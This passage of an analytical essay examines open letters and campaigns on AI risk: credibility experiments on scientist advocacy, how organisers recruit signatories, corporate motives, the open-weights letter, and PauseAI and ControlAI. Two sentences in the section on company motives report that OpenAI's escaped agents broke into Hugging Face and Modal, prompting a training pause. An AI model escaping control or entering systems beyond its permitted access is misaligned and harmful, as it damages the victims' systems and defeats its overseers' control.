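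Zhang also measured behaviour, which makes this the best evidence that losing a reputation for impartiality can reduce influence. He offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who weren't told about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who were. The endorsement therefore led some of them to pass up health information from a source they had trusted more, at a time when infections were rising. However, it did not measurably change their belief in human-caused climate change, so they may have lost trust in *Nature* without rejecting the science.

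Trump supporters who had thought a *Nature* endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure there was one. This fits Rabinovich's finding about expectations. It is a problem for organisers of AI statements, because people who have never taken a public position are probably the most persuasive signatories to outsiders but also risk the most credibility by signing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio risk less because nobody would be surprised to see them sign another statement.

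Endorsing a candidate is very different from endorsing a policy, though, and none of the statements on AI risk backs a party. Zhang's results are better evidence of what would happen if AI researchers campaigned in an election than of what happens when they sign an open letter.

### Marches and arrests

Experiments on protest seem to contradict one another. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a legal march or a blockade at which police arrested people. Some versions mentioned no scientist. In others, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either supported the protest without joining it or took part.

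The researchers measured evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favored the hypothesis that Fraser's involvement had no effect on trust in environmental scientists generally by a factor of 38. For trust in Fraser himself, the factor was under 2, which is weak evidence, and if anything people trusted him more when he took part than when he only expressed support. His involvement did not increase opposition to drilling or persuade people to give more to environmental charities.

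Thürmer and colleagues found that advocacy reduced scientists' credibility in both of their experiments. In the first, 491 Americans read about one environmental scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist 0.15 standard deviations lower on competence and slightly more hypocritical. But they agreed with both scientists about equally, so the small loss of standing did not measurably reduce persuasion.

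The second experiment, with 636 Americans in September 2025, compared a scientist arrested for helping to block freight trains with one who taught classes and organised lectures. Participants rated the arrested scientist 0.63 standard deviations lower for expertise and 0.54 lower for the credibility of the scientist's findings. This time, trust in the scientist's whole field also fell by 0.25, and participants became less willing to change their own behaviour.

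Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Dablander and colleagues measured trust in Fraser only when he supported the protest or joined it, so they could not tell how much trust he had already lost by supporting it. Thürmer and colleagues included a scientist who stayed out of activism and only taught and did research. They took their description of the arrest from a 2024 experiment by Friedman, who had found no loss of credibility compared with other kinds of public engagement. Participants rated the arrested scientist similarly in both experiments, 6.7 out of 10 in the new one and 6.1 in Friedman's. Thürmer and colleagues found a loss because their participants rated the scientist who stayed out of activism 8.2.

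The design probably also exaggerates the loss of credibility. Each participant read about both scientists, which encourages people to rate one lower than the other, whereas Dablander's participants read a single article. The descriptions differed in more than activism. In the first experiment, the activist saw no strong divide between research and politics, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". In the second, the comparison scientist openly answered questions and provided "evidence-based information", which would itself make a scientist seem more expert. On the other hand, many of Dablander's participants may barely have noticed Fraser. Only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when they described the article. The true effect of a protest therefore probably lies between the two studies' results.

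### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results on a common scale. For the opinion pieces, each figure is the difference in points divided by the standard deviation of all the ratings.

| Action | Compared with | Outcome | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an uncontroversial climate law | Describing the danger | Scientist's credibility | +0.20 |
| Telling people to remove garden tiles | Neutral text | Scientist's credibility | About +0.2 |
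| Attending rallies and writing to politicians | Lectures and interviews | Scientist's competence | −0.15 |
| Proposing compulsory flu vaccination | Describing the danger | Scientist's credibility | −0.27 |
| Blocking trains and being arrested | Teaching and research | Credibility of findings | −0.54 |
| Endorsing Biden, among Trump supporters | News of a redesign | Trust that *Nature* is informed | −0.85 |

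Popular proposals are at the top, and confrontation and party politics are at the bottom. The experiments measured different outcomes in different audiences, so small gaps between rows don't mean much. But the largest loss is more than five times the loss from rallies and letters, and differences in measurement are unlikely to explain all of that.

The audience's politics also explains some of the variation. In the arrest experiment, people who did not consider themselves activists rated the arrested scientist's credibility 1.8 points lower than the other scientist's, on a scale of 0 to 10. Among self-described activists, the gap was only 0.8 points. Left-leaning participants also reacted less strongly. A survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues found that 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Yet Dablander and colleagues found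 no sign that Republicans reacted differently to a scientist's involvement, although Republicans trusted Fraser less to begin with. People may learn little about a scientist from one more protest when the topic already divides them this sharply.

Tone seems to matter less. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), an experiment with 882 Americans, found that a climate scientist who expressed fear or hope, or told a story about his family in a heat wave, was not significantly less credible than one who stuck to neutral facts. AI researchers who admit they are frightened may therefore be risking less credibility than they think.

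*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* says the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, and that any effects were modest. Several of the review's six authors ran studies described here, so it isn't a fully independent check. Its conclusion still looks right for ordinary advocacy, but the effect on *Nature*'s credibility among Trump supporters was more than modest.

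The argument that scientists should stay impartial to keep the public's trust therefore mostly holds for partisan statements, but mostly not for mild ones. A researcher who declined to sign the CAIS statement only to protect their public credibility was probably too cautious.

### The judgement of colleagues

The participants in all of these experiments were members of the public, but researchers may have been worrying about their credibility with other scientists, who review their papers, award grants and make appointments. Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 people in climate science, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, between April and August 2018. All but six were natural scientists, and the others mostly helped scientists communicate. Interviewees who worried that advocacy would make their science look biased were mainly concerned about losing the trust of fellow scientists.

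Outsiders can't easily tell whether a climate model is sound, so they depend on experts to judge one another's objectivity. If colleagues doubt a scientist's objectivity, the public's good opinion does little to help get a paper published. One interviewee recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing the interviewee's group of seeking fame. Others feared that a colleague's outspokenness would damage their own reputations.

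Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but worried about their careers, and some planned to wait until they were established. Such scientists would be missing from a list of signatories even if they fully agreed with the statement. An organiser who saw only eminent professors on the list might mistake younger scientists' job insecurity for a lower level of concern.

The interviewees also objected to scientists who use their authority outside their expertise. Some had tried to avoid this by saying they were speaking as citizens, but found that audiences still treated them as experts. A computer scientist who signs a call for an international prohibition has the same problem, since readers are unlikely to separate their knowledge of AI from their opinion of treaties. Thürmer and colleagues suggest scientists should stress their role as private citizens during activism, but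 the interviews give some reason to doubt that this works.

Silence also carries some risk. One interviewee who had said nothing on contested topics was accused of advocating for the other side. Many interviewees felt a duty to warn people about harm, and one compared a silent scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient about cancer. Colleagues can therefore punish a researcher for signing or for not signing, depending on what most of them think.

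These interviews are good evidence of what scientists fear, but weaker evidence of what happens to them. The researchers chose some participants deliberately and found others through existing contacts, so the sample can't show how common the fears are. Measuring the actual harm would require asking reviewers or hiring committees to judge identical work attributed to scientists who had and hadn't signed a statement. For an organiser who wants status more than reach, that result would be more useful than another survey of the public.

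### From climate scientists to AI researchers

None of the experiments described here featured an AI researcher or asked people to judge someone who had signed an open letter. The closest case is Dr Fraser, who supports a protest without joining it. Dablander and colleagues warn against confidently applying their results to other kinds of scientist, because the public doesn't judge all scientists the same way. AI researchers differ from climate scientists in several ways that could change the result.

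The most important difference between AI and climate science is that AI researchers agree much less about the danger. One of the messages in Zhang's experiment cited 97% agreement among climate scientists that humans are changing the climate. The AI researchers in Field's survey were split over whether people overstate catastrophic risks. A climate scientist who opposes oil drilling can start from facts that nearly all colleagues accept, but an AI researcher who signs a call for prohibition takes a side in a scientific dispute as well as a political one. Journalists can easily find an eminent opponent, and colleagues are more likely to think the signatory is misusing their authority. AI researchers therefore probably lose more credibility among their peers than climate scientists do, at least for strong statements.

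Commercial interests make motives harder to judge. Beall and colleagues cite research in which people trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they suspected of seeking personal gain. They also cite a long-standing finding that people trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests. An AI company employee who warns about the company's products could benefit from the second effect, since the warning might lead to rules that cost the employer money. But a suspicious reader could take the same warning as a boast about how powerful the products are. Hinton avoided much of this suspicion by leaving Google before he spoke out, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could not avoid it when they signed the CAIS statement. The climate experiments provide little evidence about people in their position.

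Party lines are also less fixed. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 statement, so neither Republicans nor Democrats can easily treat it as the other side's cause. Thürmer and colleagues suspect that the penalty for activism would be smaller on less polarised subjects. The lack of a clear party divide should protect AI researchers from the kind of loss *Nature* suffered, as long as AI safety doesn't become one party's policy. But they could still lose credibility by proposing something unpopular, as Beall's fictional expert did when he recommended compulsory flu vaccination without mentioning a party or a candidate.

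Finally, signatories act as a group, while most of the experiments featured one scientist acting alone. A long list of names could make each person seem less eccentric, or make a whole field look like a lobby. Dablander and colleagues cite a 2024 study of collective advocacy by climate scientists as finding no loss of credibility, which is mildly reassuring. But climate scientists who sign together present a view that most of their field shares, and the signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence can't yet claim that.

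## What the organiser brings: money, reputation and contacts

Before asking researchers to sign a statement, the organiser has usually drafted it, approached well-known people, arranged a way to check names and lined up journalists. Some of these jobs need money and some need staff, but the hardest depend on people trusting the organiser.

### From draft to launch

One person can draft a statement for almost nothing, but drafting is slow and delicate when several organisations have to accept the same words. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Nate Soares was sure that everyone's communications teams had "fought hard" over the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman said OpenAI "helped participate in the language", according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. If an organiser lets a company edit the text, the company is more likely to endorse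 it but can also remove whatever would hurt it most. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell what OpenAI changed.

Organisers need contacts to sound out well-known people, but those people must still be willing to sign the text. Max Tegmark put the superintelligence statement to the heads of US AI companies in person, which few organisers could do, and they turned him down.

The next step, private circulation, works only if people trust the organiser to keep their names secret until launch. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says Bloomberg was first to report that *Pacing the Frontier* was circulating. Bloomberg's report evidently didn't stop more than a thousand people from signing, but a leak could easily scare off someone who had promised to sign only if colleagues did.

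Checking names takes the most staff. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) built a system that emailed signatories at their work addresses. Some people overlooked the email, so the organisers made it more eye-catching and added a warning to the form. They also had to decide whether each person was distinguished enough to appear, because they thought a minimum standard would give the list more authority. Even with a team working around the clock, they fell behind. One researcher who had been recruiting others complained that new names weren't appearing. Somebody had already told the researcher that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. The researcher offered to find volunteers for any future statement, so CAIS may have lacked planning more than money.

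Organisers also decide how signatories' names appear. An OpenAI employee known online as roon signed *Pacing the Frontier* under a real name, but the organisers listed the pseudonym instead because they thought it was "cooler".

A website is cheap, and so is press coverage if the signatories are famous enough. On the day of the CAIS launch, Dan Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. An organiser without famous signatories would have to pay for similar attention or work for it over months. An organiser who then opens the form to the public must again check names, and many more of them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a vetting team, which two people working in their spare time could not match.

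### How much money matters

FLI is by far the richest of these organisers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. CAIS has had much less. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023. The organisers with the least money are PauseAI, a protest group that relies largely on volunteers, and Mateusz Bagiński and Ishual, who circulated their ban statement as individuals.

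The organiser's money does not seem to decide who signs. FLI is richer than CAIS, but CAIS got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and FLI got none of them in 2025. In January 2015, when FLI was less than a year old, the founders of DeepMind and the president of the field's main scientific society signed its letter. Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI a few days later. By 2025 FLI had received hundreds of millions of dollars more but had lost the company leaders' support.

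These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of money. FLI asked for research in 2015 and for a prohibition in 2025, and by then the people it approached had gone from running laboratories to running some of the most valuable companies in the world. Reputation also attracts money, as it did with Musk's gift, so a rich organiser may have attracted its signatories and its donors through the same earlier success. A better test would be to send the same text to two random halves of a list of researchers, from a wealthy institute to one half and from an unknown volunteer to the other, though this would still measure the effects of wealth and fame together.

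Money probably adds more to an organiser's reach than to its status. An institute with more than 35 staff can brief dozens of news outlets, run a sign-up form for months and vet more than a hundred thousand names. The two organisers of the ban statement could contact safety researchers themselves, but they had no comparable way to reach a retired general or a television presenter.

### Who is asking

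The organiser's reputation can repel people as well as attract them. Some critics of the 2023 pause letter objected to FLI and its allies as much as to the text. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported complaints that many of the letter's organisers and supporters were longtermists, who give great moral weight to the lives of people in the distant future. The philosopher Émile Torres accused longtermists of creating the problem themselves by promoting advanced AI as a saviour until billionaires paid companies to build it.

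Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, became one of the best-known critics of FLI's letter, even though it listed a paper of hers first among its references. She agreed with FLI that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, and she might have supported a letter about reckless companies, but she denied that anyone was building a "digital mind". She was worried about concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on.

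CAIS had a shorter public record in 2023, which gave people less to object to. It also presented itself mainly as a research organisation, although it listed advocacy among its methods.

The four organisers of *We Must Act Now* relied on their standing among fellow economists. All four study the economics of AI, so an economist who received the text could judge them by their research and didn't have to assess an advocacy group. Reuters counted fifteen Nobel laureates on the launch list and the organisers counted sixteen, or about 7% and 8% of signatories, compared with about 0.5% for FLI's superintelligence statement. The subject also helped, since Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Michael Spence were signing a text about their own field.

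The economists were not entirely independent of the companies. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers and a professor at the University of Virginia, had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March, according to The Express Tribune. Other members of that team signed, as did Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. A charge that the statement was company-backed, based on these ties, would have been hard to sustain because so many academics signed and the request for research and preparation doesn't obviously favour any one company.

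Employees have a different advantage: they can ask colleagues they see every day. But two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped them organise *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder. The profile *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, on the site of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes a Guidelight employee's work as standards and assessments for safe AI development. Encode is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI legislation.

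Little is known about what each of them did, but it is easy to see why employees of rival companies would want a go-between. Someone at Google may not want to give an OpenAI employee a list of worried colleagues, and a nonprofit can hold the names for everyone. Outsiders had also organised "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. But a group that writes standards or lobbies for laws has its own reasons to want the government to take up the subject.

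| Type of organiser | Example | Whom it recruited well | Main handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning institute | FLI, Statement on Superintelligence | Public figures and the general public | Its history of strong demands |
| Research nonprofit | CAIS, Statement on AI Risk | Researchers and company leaders | Too few people to process signatures quickly |
| Colleagues in one discipline | *We Must Act Now* | Nobel laureates in economics | Less authority outside economics |
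| Company staff, with nonprofits | *Pacing the Frontier* | Senior staff of rival companies | Suspicion of commercial motives |

### Marketing and favourable rules

Critics say company-backed statements are marketing, because executives who warn that their technology could end the world are also telling investors how powerful it is. Critics also see the statements as a form of regulatory capture, in which established companies press for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

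Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the CAIS statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted regulators from harms that AI was already causing, such as exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" and called the statement a form of bluffing. But in an email to Popular Science, he wrote that "Most of them" meant well.

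Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. That answers the complaint about distraction but doesn't address motive. The list of signatories is a better defence on that point, since it included many professors with no AI product to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just resigned from Google. The accusation fits the executives better. Two weeks before he signed, Altman had told a Senate committee that he favoured licences for the most capable models. OpenAI could have obtained such licences more easily than a start-up.

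The criticism was sharper in 2026 because the signatories were company staff. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is false for most of the signatories, since an engineer at Google can't stop Google. The criticism has more force against Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

Amodei's defence, which is in the statement he signed, is that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause and a third party to support it, but not a pause itself. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law, so even companies that all wanted to slow down would have reason to involve the government.

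Competition explains why a company wouldn't stop, but not why it wouldn't do more safety work by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the statement, thought all the laboratories were massively underinvesting in safety work and that spending more would be in their own interest. If he is right, competition doesn't fully excuse their underinvestment.

The accusation of regulatory capture is weakened by the fact that a limit on the pace of frontier development would bind the leading companies first and give everyone behind them time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also held back their rivals, for instance by restricting models that anyone can download. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves the governance tools undefined, so its text supports neither reading. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI commented that he hoped the tools would not become sprawling or excessive, which would be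 an odd wish if he wanted to burden competitors with regulation.

Critics can also point to OpenAI's conduct. Its published plans include building an automated AI researcher, and it expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Paul Roetzer, who runs the training company SmarterX, summed up OpenAI's position as "You're asking the government to save you from yourself." But he thought people who explained everything by regulatory capture were ignoring too much evidence of real danger.

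Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman's main topic in White House meetings that week was the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, rather than pacing. That looks like marketing, although officials can't plan for a powerful model they don't know about. Axios also reports that he wanted the government, rather than any single company, to control the tools.

### The open-weights letter

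Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, many of the same companies had backed a letter with a very different emphasis. It was about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, that performed nearly as well as the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models.

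On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared the letter in his first post on X. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it and counts 235 companies among the signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which joined after the first version. Microsoft gathered over six times as many organisations in ten days as FLI lists for its Pro-Human declaration. Microsoft's job was easier because it was asking businesses to defend something many of them use or sell.

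The signatories argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, keep prices down and let more people find flaws. They accepted that developers can't recall a model after releasing it, but thought that attackers would have advanced AI anyway and that defenders needed it too. They also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, and not to impose "premature restrictions".

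Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described what some of these companies stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic start making their own chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models are cheap. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol, and may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Forlini thought that some of the concern was probably genuine, but that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing it.

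Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Amodei published a reply in which he denied ever seeking a ban on open models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. He rejected the accusation that Anthropic was protecting its closed models from competition, but he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example, in Anthropic's published position, was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

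All three measures could help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and limits on distillation would hamper its Chinese rivals, and large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya judged Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but noted that restricted access might favour large AI companies. Amodei and Huang could each be sincere and correct and still benefit commercially.

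OpenAI endorsed both letters. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a signatory can want open models today and a way to slow the most advanced research later. Hugging Face and Modal, the two companies that OpenAI's escaped agents broke into that month, still signed the open-weights letter.

Meta was more visibly divided. On the day its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Sixty-two people at Meta had signed by that evening. They had little to gain from contradicting Zuckerberg, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than those of Anthropic staff, whose employer had endorsed the text.

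### Evidence that would separate concern from interest

A signature is good evidence of sincerity only if a sincere person is much more likely to sign than a cynical one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of sincerity by the ratio of those two probabilities. To use invented figures, suppose an executive is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 80% of sincere executives and 60% of cynical ones would sign a popular statement, a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 57%. If 30% of sincere executives but only 3% of cynical ones would delay a profitable model without being ordered to, a delay raises it to 91%. This is why an act that costs the company money can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a free signature.

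Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. The pause was expensive, so it is some evidence of the company's priorities, but it followed a public embarrassment and a cynical company might have done the same. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be more convincing. An Anthropic policy defines a threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. A company's response to reaching a threshold like that, with a competitor close behind, would reveal more about its priorities than its chief executive's signature does.

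Altman has also been inconsistent. He favoured licensing in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that ill-considered rules should not slow America down (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). In June 2026 he opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*), and in July his company endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. A company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to campaign against mandatory approval, but steady concern doesn't explain the record well either. He may have changed his mind as the models and the politics changed, or supported safety measures mainly while they were still hypothetical.

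Lobbying is harder to fake than a statement, because companies lobby on the details of actual bills. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all spend money on politics to influence AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave $26 million to a fund that supports Donald Trump. If a company publicly endorses pacing but then lobbies to weaken every bill that would make it possible, the endorsement was probably marketing. Internal emails and early drafts would be even better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them except in court.

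The 267 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously on launch day got no publicity from it. Many probably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested, but so many people are unlikely to have hidden their names as part of an advertising campaign.

Motives matter much more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how close a laboratory is to automating its own research, than for arguments that anyone can examine, such as whether competing companies can slow down without a referee. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, made a similar point about OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, telling Fortune (2026) that the company was "the most interested party" in the debate but that this was no reason to dismiss the paper.

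## Open letters compared with campaigns

Someone who signs an open letter endorses one text on one day and can then drop the subject. Joining a campaign is a larger commitment, because supporters stay associated with it, follow its tactics and may have to answer for what other members do.

### What supporters take on

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants governments to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually through a binding treaty. Its members accept rules on behaviour. Before a demonstration outside the European Parliament in February 2026, it got police authorisation and asked everyone planning to come to read its code of conduct.

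Campaign members also have to promote a single demand. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Yet even they regard the pause as a means to an end and would back a better means if one emerged. Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could publish reservations like that next to their names, which people marching in a protest can't do.

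Researchers probably worry most about having to answer for other people. PauseAI's British branch marched through London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which opposes social harms from existing AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. "We do not agree on everything," Fournes told the crowd, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In December, Pull the Plug organised another march, this time with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) describes hundreds of people following giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to Downing Street, many of them protesting about data centres' energy use. A computer scientist who joined the February march because of extinction risk might not have wanted to be linked with the December one.

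Supporters of the same campaign can want opposite things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's effort to have the UK recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes her saying that success would also include "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". Some people who support ControlAI because they want AI companies to slow down would presumably not call that success.

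Established researchers tend to help campaigns without joining them. Stuart Russell met PauseAI in the week of the London march and told the group that the world was on course to lose control of AI. According to PauseAI's website, he also spoke to members of the European Parliament alongside Fournes. This takes more involvement than signing a letter, but Russell can choose his own words at a meeting and doesn't have to defend other people's slogans.

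Campaigners can also use a researcher's authority. In September 2026 protesters gathered outside Downing Street after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described them as taking scientists' warning to the prime minister. Campaigners can therefore quote even researchers who avoid campaigns to protect their neutrality. The experiments on scientists who protest suggest that a lawful march does little harm to public trust, but they did not test what happens when a scientist's allies behave badly.

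### From street protests to private briefings

PauseAI uses protests to show politicians how many people care. da Rui and Fournes report that it has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers, on less than $600,000 in three years. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people joined the February march from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Mills reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November.

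*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that attendance at the British branch's protests has roughly doubled every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 710 by 21 November, and the November rally drew more than that. Two protests are not much evidence of a trend, though, and organisers often supply the figures. If attendance kept doubling every seven months, in about four years a single PauseAI rally would match the 134,015 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence.

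A separate group called Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported that dozens of protesters took part. They wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Michael Trazzi, speaking for the group, thought the pause would be enforceable once everyone had agreed to it. This demand resembles the conditional commitments that organisers offer nervous signatories, but it applies to companies rather than people. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reported that the group also rallied on 17 September outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce.

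ControlAI works mainly through private meetings, in which its staff brief politicians one at a time about the risk of extinction from superintelligence and then ask each to take a public position. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also gives members of the public tools for writing to their representatives.

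The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organises letters but also pays for publicity. Besides its multimillion-dollar American campaign of 2026, it offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital media based on *Keep the Future Human*. In the newsletter announcing the deadline, FLI also promoted a YouTube channel's video about the superintelligence statement and a weekly series by its director of policy. This publicity can reach people who would never read an open letter. But viewers don't sign anything, so an organiser can't show a politician how many of them agreed.

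FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines features of a letter and a campaign. Its endorsers include PauseAI, ControlAI, the consumer group Public Citizen, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest federation of unions. A teachers' union can endorse the same declaration as PauseAI without joining its marches, which probably made the coalition easier to assemble.

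An organisation that endorses the declaration can do much more for the campaign than an individual signatory can. A union's leaders, for example, can use its staff, newsletters and lobbyists if they want to act on the declaration later. But the union's endorsement doesn't show that its members agree, or that anyone asked them, so it would be a mistake to count the whole membership as support.

### Reach and status

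Letters usually reach more people than protests, and much faster. FLI collected almost 65,000 signatures in about ten days, while PauseAI needed more than three years to draw 1,000 people to a rally. Spending a day at a protest requires far more commitment than filling in an online form, though.

ControlAI's mailing list is a fairer comparison, because joining one takes about as much effort as signing. With over 200,000 subscribers, it is longer than any of the signature lists on AI risk. About a quarter of the subscribers live in Britain, and they have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, so at most about a fifth of them have written. Still, ControlAI can write to its subscribers again when a vote is coming, whereas an organiser who collects only names for publication has no way to contact the signatories.

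The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress political leaders through their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Da Rui and Fournes use his list to explain what they are trying to build. Open letters can show worthiness, through the signatories' standing, and numbers. But they are poor evidence of commitment, because an official who reads 130,000 names learns little about how many of those people would change their vote.

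Among experts, letters have much more status than campaigns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed several letters, and no campaign has recruited a comparable group of scientists as members. The campaign group ControlAI gets most of its status from politicians. Its *Campaign Statement* lists supporters including the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, a former defence secretary and two bishops. Its best-known endorsement outside politics comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

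Campaigners also cite open letters for the status of their signatories. ControlAI begins its statement to politicians by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement of 2023. PauseAI reminded journalists in February 2026 that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a warning. Neither group could have got those people to join a protest.

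### Access to legislators

The fullest account of ControlAI's lobbying is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author from Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose all this, but most of their figures on ControlAI come from ControlAI itself.

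They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. ControlAI's staff had no contacts when they began approaching politicians sixteen months earlier. Of the signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. Almost three months later, Ahmed gave the total as more than 125 in an independent report, so either recruitment had slowed or the number was out of date.

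About three full-time ControlAI staff held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after meeting them. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more sympathetic than their colleagues, so ControlAI can't expect to win over half of Parliament in the same way.

Politicians who sign also endorse less than the campaign wants. ControlAI seeks a ban on superintelligence, but its statement asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the British government had already promised. Signatories also endorse a sentence reporting that eminent people have called the risk of extinction from AI a priority, without saying themselves that AI could cause extinction. lgonza treats the statement as recognition of extinction risk, which goes a little further than the text. ControlAI seems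 to have learned, as Dan Hendrycks did at CAIS, that people will sign a mild text more readily.

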